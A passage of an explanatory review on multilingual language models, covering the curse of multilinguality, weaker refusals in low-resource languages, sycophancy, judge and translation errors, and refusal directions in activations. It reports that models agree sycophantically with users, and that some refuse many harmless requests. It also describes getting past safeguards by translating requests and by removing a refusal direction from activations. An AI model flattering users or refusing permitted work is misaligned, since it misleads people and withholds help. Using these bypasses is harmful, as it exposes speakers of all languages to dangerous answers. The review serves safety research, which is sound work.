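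In another set of runs, the total amount of training data stayed the same regardless of the number of languages, and the decline grew to about 52%. The paper treats this as further evidence that data volume is not the cause. But with a fixed total, each language has fewer examples as the number of languages grows. A lack of data would also produce a steeper decline, so the 40% drop is better evidence.

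Even that figure may partly reflect too little training in each language. The model trained for at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, or about 2 million tokens in total. That is enough to go through the English examples 58 times, but all twelve datasets only 7 times. The paper does not separate the effect of too little training from other causes.

Spanish and Italian were exceptions. The model made the text worse overall in both languages, but less so when it also learned other languages. Their datasets contained the fewest words that needed changing, roughly 550 in Spanish and 920 in Italian. This fits the usual pattern in which languages with little data gain from transfer, even when the model is so small that other languages get worse results.

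### How much room languages need in principle

If many languages could not fit into a model of reasonable size even in theory, better data would not help much. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (August 2026) proves a theorem about one version of this problem, which concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or texts. An embedding with 1,000 numbers is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the embeddings of texts with similar meanings usually point in similar directions. In the theorem, capacity means the number of dimensions.

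It then defines a perfect multilingual space by three conditions:

- Within each language, similarities have the same order as in a good reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in the reference space, the German "Hund" must be closer to "Katze" than to "bellen".
- Translations are closer to each other than to any other concept in any language. "Dog" must be closer to "Hund" than to "cat" or "Katze".
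- No two points coincide, so "dog" and "Hund" remain distinguishable.

The proof constructs such a space. It takes the reference position of each concept and attaches a language tag, a few extra numbers that are the same for every word in a language. If the concept and the tag have equal weight, the similarity of two words is the average of their concept similarity and their tag similarity. Suppose the concepts of dog and cat have a similarity of 0.8, and the English and German tags have a similarity of 0.9. A similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical. Then:

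- "dog" and "Hund" have a similarity of (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95;
- "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.90;
- "dog" and "Katze" have a similarity of (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85.

"Hund" is closest to "dog", as the definition requires. Every word in a language has the same tag, so the order of similarities within the language stays the same.

The remaining task is to find enough tags that are similar but not identical. The number of such tags that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. The proof also shows that no arrangement can achieve slower growth than this. In practice, 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, about as many as exist.

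The theorem assumes that all languages share the same concepts and the same relations between them. Languages with concepts of their own would need more dimensions. More importantly, dimensions are only one part of capacity. A real model also has to learn the position of each word, and it needs parameters to store the vocabulary and grammar of 7,000 languages, however well the positions are arranged. Even if a good arrangement exists, training may not find it.

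The same paper tested how training falls short, using small models trained on 10 to 100 languages in eight set-ups. The set-ups differed in whether the total amount of text grew with the number of languages, how the text was divided among them, and whether the evaluation covered all the languages or only the original ten. In four set-ups, every measure of the embeddings got worse as languages were added. In the other four, where the evaluated languages generally kept plenty of text, at least one measure stayed level or improved. For example, when the ten original languages kept all their text, their embeddings were about as good with 100 languages as with 10. These results, from much smaller models, agree with those of Foroutan and colleagues.

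### Separate parameters for each language

Earlier researchers mostly assumed that languages interfere with each other by competing for parameters, so they tried giving each language some parameters of its own. In 2022, Pfeiffer and colleagues proposed a modular design that does this. According to Foroutan and colleagues, Pfeiffer's group studied the problem in a model with 270 million parameters and 75 languages.

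Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, went further and trained separate models, which they called experts. Each expert started as a copy of XGLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, and was trained on its own group of languages without sharing updates with the others. For comparison, the researchers trained one more copy on all 16 languages, using as many tokens as the experts used together.

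They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is again better. With 10.5 billion training tokens, the shared model averaged 12.97, while eight experts, each trained on two similar languages, averaged 12.19. With 21 billion tokens, the averages were 12.68 for the shared model and 11.77 for the experts, a slightly wider gap. The two-language experts beat the shared model in all 16 languages, although the gain in English was tiny.

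This result supports interference as an explanation, because languages did better when updates from most other languages could no longer change their parameters. It does not prove that interference caused the loss, because separation also added capacity. The eight experts had 13.6 billion parameters in total, compared with 1.7 billion in the shared model. Each expert also trained on the same number of tokens, so some smaller languages may have received more training than in the shared model. Mixture-of-experts models, such as those of Dag and colleagues, raise a similar problem when extra experts increase the total number of parameters. A fairer test of interference would compare separate experts with a shared model of the same total size.

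Sixteen single-language experts did worse than eight two-language experts in 15 of the 16 languages, even though they had twice as many parameters per language. The exception was Swahili, which was paired with Vietnamese, a very different language. So at this amount of training, an expert with 1.7 billion parameters was large enough for two similar languages, and they helped each other more than any competition for parameters hurt them.

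Changing the order of training did not remove interference. Foroutan and colleagues introduced languages in stages while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Each time they added new languages, loss in the earlier ones rose temporarily. Final loss in languages other than English was about the same as in a model trained on all the languages from the start. English did better in some runs, but mainly because the model had seen more English text. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that fixed capacity causes the remaining interference, which is plausible, but staged training alone cannot confirm it.

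### How far the capacity explanation holds

Limited capacity is a cause of the curse in small models. Both Kesen and colleagues and Dag and colleagues found losses that a lack of text cannot explain, and they recovered most of the loss by adding parameters. The small positive exponent in the *ATLAS* formula also suggests that increasing the number of languages in itself causes some loss.

In models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the evidence suggests that the loss is due more to the data than to limited capacity. Languages whose training text was not reduced lost almost no performance. The clearest losses appeared when a language's text was reduced or when the model trained heavily on very small languages. At this size, it is therefore more accurate to say that languages share a fixed amount of training, some of it on poor text, than to say, as is common, that they share a fixed number of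 parameters.

Limited capacity probably matters even less for English and other high-resource languages in today's largest models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters. However, whether a model runs short of capacity also depends on how much text it is trained on, and commercial developers use much more. The 3-billion-parameter models of Foroutan and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 33 per parameter. According to Wang and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 trained on 9 trillion, or about 9,000 per parameter. A model trained on that much text may have little spare capacity, so adding languages could reduce its performance more than the research models suggest. The capacity explanation is most credible for these small, heavily trained models, which developers often build to run on phones and laptops.

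The answer is least certain for low-resource languages. Most of the experiments measured what English and other large languages lose, and languages such as Yoruba have so little text that a shortage of data can hide a shortage of capacity. A researcher could test this by training models of different sizes on much more good Yoruba text, perhaps produced by translation. Until someone does, weak performance or weak refusals in Yoruba are poor evidence that a model is too small.

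## How much weaker are refusals in low-resource languages?

The gap in refusals between English and low-resource languages depends on the model. It was large in three small open models. Some newer open models answer harmful requests far more often outside English, while others almost never answer them in any language. Measurement errors can greatly change the measured gap, but they are unlikely to explain the largest differences.

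Lemofouet and colleagues report that in 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach could often get past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, just by translating requests into a low-resource language. Later studies cover more languages and also check whether models refuse harmless requests.

### Refusal rates by tier

Aziz and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Google's Gemma-2-9B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They put 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests to each model in each of 23 languages, of which ten were high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource. The models refused the following percentages:

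| Model | Harmful, high | Harmful, medium | Harmful, low | Harmless, high | Harmless, medium | Harmless, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 9.8 |

Most of the drop is in the low tier. Refusals of harmful requests fall by an average of 9 points from the high tier to the medium tier, and by another 35 from the medium tier to the low tier. An Arabic speaker gets almost the same protection from these models as a Polish speaker, but an Amharic speaker gets far less.

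Refusals of harmless requests rise from about 1% in the high tier to 9.8% in the low tier, so the models are not simply answering everything more readily. Average selectivity falls from about 87 to 34. Without Yoruba, which has an unusually large effect on the harmless rate, low-tier refusal rates average 6.5% for harmless requests and still 43.9% for harmful ones.

Refusal rates also differ greatly between models in the same language. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of the harmful requests, Llama 38.6% and Qwen 22.9%. Gemma has only slightly more parameters than the other two, so its size probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

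Qwen did worst in Amharic, where it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. Its few refusals were apparently unrelated to whether a request was harmful. These rates cannot show whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. However, Aziz and colleagues argue, based on internal activations, that the models often still recognise harm in low-resource languages.

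### Unsafe answers in English and in translation

Neuwinger and colleagues measured unsafe answers instead of refusals, and covered 60 languages. They took 200 harmful English requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and produced variants of each in English and in the other languages, over 170,000 in total. They also wrote harmless requests with closely matching wording to measure over-refusal. The table gives unsafe-answer rates and, in the last column, the share of harmless requests refused, all in percent:

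| Model | Original English | English variants | Translated variants | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
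| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

(Apertus is a Swiss family of open models. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag all worked on version 1.5.)

Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers to the original English requests, but the rate was 13.7% when the requests were translated, so testing only in English would have missed the problem. Qwen3.5-27B gave almost no unsafe answers in any language and refused only 3.5% of the harmless requests, so a model can avoid a gap between languages without over-refusing as heavily as GPT-OSS-20B. However, Qwen3.5-27B refused 17.0% of a second set of harmless requests.

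Llama-3.3-70B seems safer in other languages than in English, with unsafe answers to 5.3% of the translated variants and 8.0% of the English variants. The two sets differ in little except language, so this is a fairer comparison than one with the original English requests, where the rate is 13.0%. Rewriting the requests accounts for 5.0 of the 7.7 points between the original requests and the translated variants.

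The remaining difference partly reflects how cautious Llama is in each language. In Dutch, it gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of harmful requests, a lower rate than in English, but it also refused 27.8% of harmless requests, compared with 0.7% in English.

Llama did worse in some languages than in English, where its rate was 8.0%. The rate was 16.0% in Yoruba, 15.7% in Nepali, 14.5% in Japanese and 14.0% in Bengali, and it averaged 10.9% across the five African languages (Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu). About two thirds of the 60 languages are European, and many of those have low rates, which pulls the overall average down.

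Apertus-v1.5-8B's average is even more misleading. Its overall rate in translation was 1.9%, but it averaged 9.5% in the five African languages and reached 15.5% in Yoruba. The model refused fewer harmful requests and fewer harmless ones in Yoruba than in English. It refused 3.1% of harmless requests in Yoruba, compared with 33.0% in English. By contrast, the older models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused more harmless requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

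Neuwinger and colleagues repeated the test with 500 requests from another collection, WildGuardMix, in 44 languages. Olmo again gave more unsafe answers in translation (10.7%, against 4.1% for the English variants), and Llama again gave more in English (11.9%, against 5.6% in translation). Gemma-4-31B had been slightly less safe in English on the first test but was safer in English on this one, with 1.6% unsafe answers against 3.2% in translation. A small difference between English and other languages may therefore depend on which requests the testers chose.

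The gap varies between models. Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B are similar in size, yet translation made almost no difference to one and a large difference to the other. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that a model's safety training matters more than its size. This comparison fits that suggestion, although the two models also differ in pretraining data and other ways. Finding out how well a particular model refuses in Hausa therefore requires testing that model in Hausa.

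Both studies tested only open models, whose parameters anyone can download, so their figures are weak evidence about commercial chatbots, which may have had more safety training in other languages. Aziz and colleagues caution that their analysis may not apply to the most advanced models.

### Agreeing with the user

Trained behaviours other than refusal can also be weaker in some languages. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when the opinion is false or harmful. They tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages, on 33 topics ranging from entertainment to illegal activities.

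Each prompt had two prepared replies, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or declines. The models did not write replies themselves. Instead, the study compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two prepared ones. A reply's score is the model's loss on it with the sign reversed, so a higher score means a more probable reply. The loss is averaged per token, so longer replies do not score lower merely because they are longer. If the agreeing reply scores −1.2 and the disagreeing one −1.5, the model counts as sycophantic on that prompt. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which this happens, and a model that chose at random would have a rate of 50%.

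Shah and colleagues sort languages differently from Aziz and colleagues. Their high-resource group has 19 languages, and their low-resource group has 14, including Hindi, which is medium-resource by its share of Common Crawl. A third group, which they call zero-shot, has five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from instruction-tuning data.

All six models were more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. The difference ranged from 11.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 in Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages. Several models preferred the agreeing reply on more than 70% of safety-critical prompts in the zero-shot languages. That is well above chance, so the models were not merely guessing at prompts they could not understand.

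The increase was about as large on neutral topics (18.2 points in Qwen 2.5 7B) as on safety-critical ones (19.8 points). If the safety training alone had failed to transfer, the increase should have been much larger on safety-critical topics. The result looks more like a general weakening of trained behaviour in these languages. Dilution would cause that, but so would poor coverage, since languages with no safety data usually have little instruction data of any kind.

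Two of the models provide some evidence that training coverage matters. Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M were about as sycophantic in the low-resource group as in the high-resource group (differences of +0.8 and −1.0 points). Shah and colleagues attribute this to training that targeted those languages. Both models were much more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages, which that training did not cover. They conclude that coverage matters and model size does not, but they compared six models from different developers, so they cannot separate the effects of coverage and size.

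The study also overlaps with the research on refusals more than it seems to, because on safety-critical topics the disagreeing reply can itself be a refusal. Part of the result is therefore a refusal gap. And a model that picks the agreeing sentence when it has to choose between two might write something different in its own reply.

### Replies that are neither refusals nor answers

Models often produce unusable text in languages they handle poorly, and how researchers count it can change the gap several-fold. Suppose that, for two of the made-up languages in the earlier example, every reply that was neither a refusal nor an unsafe answer was gibberish. For 100 harmful requests, language A then has 90 refusals, 8 unsafe answers and 2 gibberish replies, while language C has 45 refusals, 15 unsafe answers and 40 gibberish replies.

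| How gibberish counts | Failure rate in A | Failure rate in C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a missed refusal | 10% | 55% | 45 points |
| As a safe reply | 8% | 15% | 7 points |
| Not at all | 8% | 25% | 17 points |

Aziz and colleagues count gibberish as a missed refusal, which makes the gap larger. Their refusal rate is 43.9%, but some of the other 56.1% of replies would have been useless to anyone rather than harmful. The study also stopped each reply after 128 tokens, which is less text in languages that models split into many small pieces. A model that began with a general remark may have been cut off before it refused.

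In their HarmBench test, Neuwinger and colleagues counted only unsafe content as a failure, so gibberish counted as safe, which made the gap between high- and low-resource languages smaller. For example, Olmo gave unsafe answers to 24.4% of the requests in Greek but only 7.8% in Amharic, although Amharic has much less text. Olmo may be too weak in Amharic to give a harmful answer. If so, a later version that is better at Amharic could give more unsafe answers.

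The WildGuardMix results exclude repetitive replies, empty replies and similar failures. This avoids counting gibberish as safe, but it leaves only the requests the model could handle, which are not a random sample. Apertus-70B produced endless repetition for most requests in Amharic, so its Amharic figure covers only a minority of them. These exclusions could widen or narrow the measured gap between languages.

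### Translation, judges and disputed requests

Machine translation can also distort the results. If the translation loses the harmful part of a request, a model should answer it. Aziz and colleagues would count that answer as a missed refusal, which widens the measured gap, while Neuwinger and colleagues would probably judge it safe, which narrows the gap.

Aziz and colleagues translated their requests with Google Translate, then checked the translations by translating them back into English and scoring their similarity to the originals from 0 to 100. Harmful requests scored 93.2 in Japanese and 92.1 in Amharic. That one-point difference is very unlikely to explain why Qwen2.5-7B refused 80.8% of harmful requests in Japanese and 4.4% in Amharic. Sinhala scored 94.5, higher than Japanese, but Qwen refused harmful requests only about half as often in Sinhala as in Japanese. A translation can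 score well on this check and still sound odd to a native speaker, and odd wording might itself affect refusals.

Neuwinger and colleagues asked native or fluent speakers to rate some of their requests. The average rating for naturalness was 4.43 out of 5, but the raters covered only 11 languages, none of them African or South Asian. They therefore did not check the wording in Yoruba, Hausa or Nepali, where some of the gaps were largest.

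Errors in classifying the replies are a more serious problem. Both groups used a language model as the judge, since people could not read hundreds of thousands of replies. Aziz and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human labels on 600 replies in low-resource languages. The two agreed on 92.5%. The judge labelled 146 replies as refusals and the humans 127, so it overcounted refusals. If it is more accurate in English, as seems likely, the true gap is slightly wider than reported. But the human annotators relied partly on machine translations, so their labels may contain errors too.

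The choice of judge can matter far more than this audit suggests. Aziz and colleagues reclassified the replies with two other models, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. GPT-4o-mini classified 57.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to harmful requests in Japanese and 50.5% in Korean as refusals, while PolyGuard classified about 95% as refusals in both languages. Across the four of seven medium-resource languages that PolyGuard supports, switching from GPT-4o-mini to PolyGuard shrinks the gap between Llama's average refusal rate and its high-resource average from about 16 points to 5. Much of Llama's apparent weakness in medium-resource languages may therefore be measurement error.

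PolyGuard doesn't support any of the low-resource languages. Qwen3Guard covers four of them, and using it changes the average measured rate of refusals of harmful requests in those languages by less than four points in every model. But it detects many more refusals of harmless requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, this cuts selectivity in the four languages from about 22 to 11, so by that measure the gap is wider than in the main results.

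Neuwinger and colleagues report that two judges from another model family confirmed the direction of their main results on a sample of 5,000 replies. GPT-OSS-20B's near-perfect scores could still be too high, because the judge used for the main results belongs to the same model family and may score it too generously.

The human raters accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels, but they called 19% of the "harmless" labels wrong and were unsure about another 12%, often because a fictional or softened request still seemed harmful to them.

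Disputed labels inflate over-refusal rates, but they affect comparisons between languages only if they are more common in some languages than in others. The two English raters endorsed 79 of 80 labels, while the one Croatian rater endorsed 24 of 40. If translation makes harmless requests look more suspicious, the studies overstate both over-refusal outside English and the gap in selectivity. With one or two raters per language, though, the difference may only reflect personal judgement. Disputed labels also do not explain why GPT-OSS-20B refused 36.3% of the harmless requests in English, since the raters accepted nearly all the English labels.

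### Local content

Requests translated from English usually concern things that matter to English speakers, and may leave out local extremist groups, ethnic slurs or dangerous folk remedies. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from their review that translated tests represent such harms poorly. If models have learned less about local harms in low-resource languages, translated tests understate how much weaker refusals are in those languages.

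Neuwinger and colleagues tested this by inserting real local groups, institutions and events into some of the harmful requests. Their results do not support a general rule. On the HarmBench requests, the local versions produced fewer unsafe answers than plain translations in five of seven models. But each version also exposed failures the other did not, and fewer than half of the kinds of request that produced unsafe answers did so in both versions.

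Some low-resource languages again did much worse than the average. In Hausa, the share of unsafe answers was higher for requests with local content than for the original requests, at 19.9% versus 11.0% in Llama-3.3-70B and 38.6% versus 11.1% in Apertus-v1.5-8B. These figures are rough because there were only about 170 local requests per language, and they covered only the original requests that local details fitted.

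The three small models also refused few of the harmful requests in IndoSafety, a collection in Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau that native speakers wrote or edited. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.0% of them, Gemma-2-9B 14.9% and Llama-3.1-8B 16.2%, far below their averages in the low tier of the main test. Language is probably not the only reason, because many IndoSafety requests concern misinformation, privacy or local sensitivities, and in any language models may answer these more readily than requests for weapons. Without an English version of the same requests, the effect of language can't be separated from the effect of subject.

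## What goes wrong inside the model when a refusal fails?

The small open models that researchers have examined usually still represent harmful and harmless requests differently in low-resource languages, but the difference is often too weak to trigger a refusal. Researchers disagree about whether this difference means that the model has detected the harm. Part of the difference may come from simpler cues, such as the topic of the request.

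### Two failures that look alike

Suppose someone asks a model for a phishing email in Swahili and it writes one. Perhaps the model did not detect that the request was harmful, for example because its Swahili is too weak to distinguish a phishing email from an ordinary one. Or perhaps it detected the harm and wrote the email anyway. The reply may be the same in both cases, but the model has to learn more about harm in Swahili to fix the first problem, while a much smaller adjustment might be enough to fix the second.

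The second kind of failure does seem to occur in English. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a text. The researchers examined them at the last token of the user's request, and again after a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the request and the start of the reply.

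When a model answered a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request mostly resembled its state for harmful requests it refused. Just before the reply, its state resembled that for harmless requests it answered. The models therefore seemed to detect harm first and then determine whether to refuse, so the second step could fail on its own. Removing the fixed tokens between the request and the reply reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

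### How to find a harmfulness direction

For every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of activations (3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B). To find a harmfulness direction, researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and average the activations for each set at one layer and one token. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

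v = (average for harmful − average for harmless) / length of that difference.

The harmfulness score of a new request is the projection of its activations onto v. The score measures how far the activations lie towards the harmful side, regardless of how else they vary.

Suppose a made-up model has only two activations, with a harmful average of (4, 6) and a harmless average of (1, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activations (3, 5) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. The harmful average scores 7.2 and the harmless average 2.2, so the new request looks more like a harmful one.

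The AUC (area under the curve) is the usual measure of how well such scores separate the two kinds of request. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if every score fell by the same amount.

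Researchers can also remove the direction from the activations while the model runs, or add more of it, and see whether refusals change.

### One direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a direction found in one language works in others. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who trained models on translated web pages.) Wang, Wang and colleagues subtract averages in the same way, but call the result a refusal direction because removing it stops models from refusing. They tested 14 languages, of which only Yoruba is low-resource.

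Removing the English refusal direction made models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had about the same effect. After any of these removals, the three models tested answered close to 90% or more of harmful requests in every language where refusals had previously worked. The directions were also roughly parallel across languages, which explains why they are interchangeable.

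Yoruba was the exception. Even before any intervention, the models answered between 57% (Gemma-2-9B) and 83% (Llama-3.1-8B) of harmful requests in Yoruba. Adding the English direction to Gemma cut the rate to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The direction still had some effect there, since removing it raised the rate to 87%. (The starting figure depends heavily on the judge. Aziz and colleagues used the same requests and the same model, and their judge classified 66.6% of the Yoruba replies as refusals.)

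Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals outside English to poorer separation between harmful and harmless requests inside the model. The two kinds of request formed distinct clusters in English but overlapped more in other languages, and the harmful requests that got an answer lay between the clusters. However, their measure of separation does not track refusals well. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was lower for German (0.22) than for Yoruba (0.32) or English (0.50), yet the model answered only 3.5% of harmful requests in German.

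### Lower scores in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues examined six low-resource languages. They calculated a single direction from the ten high-resource languages combined, and first checked that it affected refusals by removing it at the most effective layer. Qwen2.5-7B then refused almost no harmful requests in those ten languages, and the other two models refused fewer than 15%.

They then scored requests in the other 13 languages along the same direction. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of them and far above chance in all of them. It was often high even in languages where the model rarely refused, so many of the failures happened even though the model had some information about harm.

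But the harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages in all three models. Aziz and colleagues tested whether this mattered by adding the direction in increasing amounts. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals in low-resource languages recovered, but this took a larger amount than in high-resource languages.

### An illustration with a fixed threshold

A simple calculation illustrates how much a fall in scores could reduce refusals of harmful requests. It assumes that the model refuses whenever the score exceeds a fixed threshold, and that the scores for harmful and harmless requests each follow a normal distribution with the same spread.

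Under these assumptions, the 87.9% refusal rate for harmful requests in high-resource languages means that their average score is 1.17 standard deviations above the threshold. In low-resource languages, the refusal rate is 43.9%, which puts the average 0.15 standard deviations below the threshold. A fall of about 1.3 standard deviations is therefore enough to halve the refusal rate.

If the scores of harmless requests fall by the same amount, harmful and harmless requests remain as separable as before. Lowering the threshold by 1.3 standard deviations would fully restore refusals.

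The real figures do not fit such a clean shift, because the models also refused more harmless requests in low-resource languages:

| | High-resource | Low-resource, if all scores fall equally | Low-resource, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 87.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.1% | 0.02% | 9.8% |
| AUC under these assumptions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

To produce the measured rates, the average harmless score would have to rise by 1.0 standard deviation and the average harmful score fall by 1.3, which would bring the two groups much closer together. (Leaving out Yoruba, where the models refuse many harmless requests, gives an AUC of 0.83.) A fall in scores could therefore explain the missed refusals, but it can't be the full explanation. The calculation is weak evidence for anything more, because it treats averages over three models and many languages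 as if they came from one model, and refusals may depend on more than one score.

Fixed thresholds can fail within a single language too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in one English test set. In a second English set, where harmful requests scored lower, it caught 19% to 34%, depending on the model. The scores also separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly in that set.

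### Repairing refusals without retraining

If the information is present but the scores are off, it should be possible to correct the scores without changing the model's parameters, or weights. Aziz and colleagues built a method that does this. A small classifier uses the model's activations along ten directions derived from the high-resource languages to label the request harmful or harmless. The researchers adjust the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. If the label is "harmful", the method adds the harmfulness direction at one layer, and otherwise it removes that direction.

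The table gives average selectivity in the six low-resource languages:

| Model | Unmodified | Corrected, high-resource examples only | Corrected, with 32 + 32 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With 64 target-language examples, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 10% to 12.7%. This is a large gain for so few examples, but selectivity is still far below the level of about 87 in high-resource languages. Llama got worse without target-language examples, so its scores in low-resource languages apparently differ in ways that English or German cannot predict.

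Aziz and colleagues gave the same examples to two existing methods that also add or remove directions, CAST and AdaSteer. CAST reached a selectivity of 33.6 because it still missed nearly half of the harmful requests. AdaSteer reached only 6.8 because it refused more than half of the harmless ones. So a method that intervenes in the activations also has to pick out the right requests.

The correction also raised Qwen's refusal rate from 6.0% to 68.1% on the locally written Indonesian requests in IndoSafety. But this test contained only harmful requests, and adding the direction to every request, without using a classifier, raised the rate to 71.5%.

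The remaining failures differ between models. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 93.7% of the harmful requests that still got past, so a better classifier would fix most of them. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of such requests and the method had added the direction, but the model still did not refuse. This happened with 52.1% of all harmful requests in Amharic. Neither a lack of information about harm nor a badly placed threshold explains these cases. Some of these replies may have been garbled text, which the judge counted as a missed refusal.

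Yoruba remained difficult. Qwen's refusals of harmful requests there rose to 87.2%, but it also refused 48.6% of harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues used a translated multiple-choice exam to check whether the correction made the models less knowledgeable, and scores hardly changed. This is weak reassurance for Qwen, because the unmodified model scored only 26% to 28% in the four low-resource languages tested, where guessing would give about 25%. A model that can barely answer exam questions in Amharic probably does not understand requests in Amharic very well either, so it is unclear what the harmfulness score measures.

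### Harm or topic?

The harmless requests in the main tests by Aziz and colleagues are everyday instructions, while the harmful ones concern subjects like weapons and fraud, so a score could separate them by topic or vocabulary alone. A model may need to know only a few words of Amharic to tell a request about bombs from one about recipes.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested how well a direction in a model's activations separates harmful from harmless requests, using five models and English prompts. A direction calculated from ordinary harmful and harmless requests gave an AUC of at least 0.996 on a broad test. The AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, with the same topic and similar phrasing, such as adapting a malicious program for an attack and analysing it during an authorised investigation. At the original threshold, one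 model's score flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests as harmful.

In a direct reply to Aziz and colleagues, Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, examined the same problem across languages. They trained classifiers on English activations and applied them to nine other languages. In one version of the test, the harmless requests were everyday instructions. In the other, the requests came from XSTest, a collection built around harmless requests that sound dangerous. The results for Qwen2.5-7B include the following AUCs:

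| Language | Everyday harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The average drop was 0.017 in the high-resource languages and 0.276 in the low-resource ones (Telugu, Swahili and Amharic). In Amharic the classifier was hardly better than chance. Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, showed the same pattern.

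Poor translation is unlikely to explain all of this. Telugu and Vietnamese requests survived translation back into English about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. Tokenization may be part of the cause, since Qwen needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original and only about one in Mandarin. After Balani and Panda accounted for both translation and tokenization, the link with resource level was no longer statistically significant, but with nine languages their test could have detected only a strong link. One passage of their paper describes the harmful requests from XSTest as safe, which looks like a writing error but is worth checking against the data.

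Balani and Panda conclude that the model's internal representation of harm is worse in low-resource languages. Their results show that good separation in easier tests is weak evidence that the representation is intact. But they trained every classifier only on English, so the Amharic activations could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in a form that a classifier trained on English would miss. When Schwarz trained new classifiers on the same-topic pairs, the classifiers recovered the distinction in all three models tested.

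Where researchers read the activations also matters. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used 15 models to compare the two points Zhao and colleagues had studied. Scores taken just before the reply largely followed each model's own decision whether to refuse. Scores taken at the end of the request depended much less on that decision, but became less accurate when the researchers reworded the requests. A simple classifier based on word counts then ranked requests by harm better than the score Zhao and colleagues had proposed.

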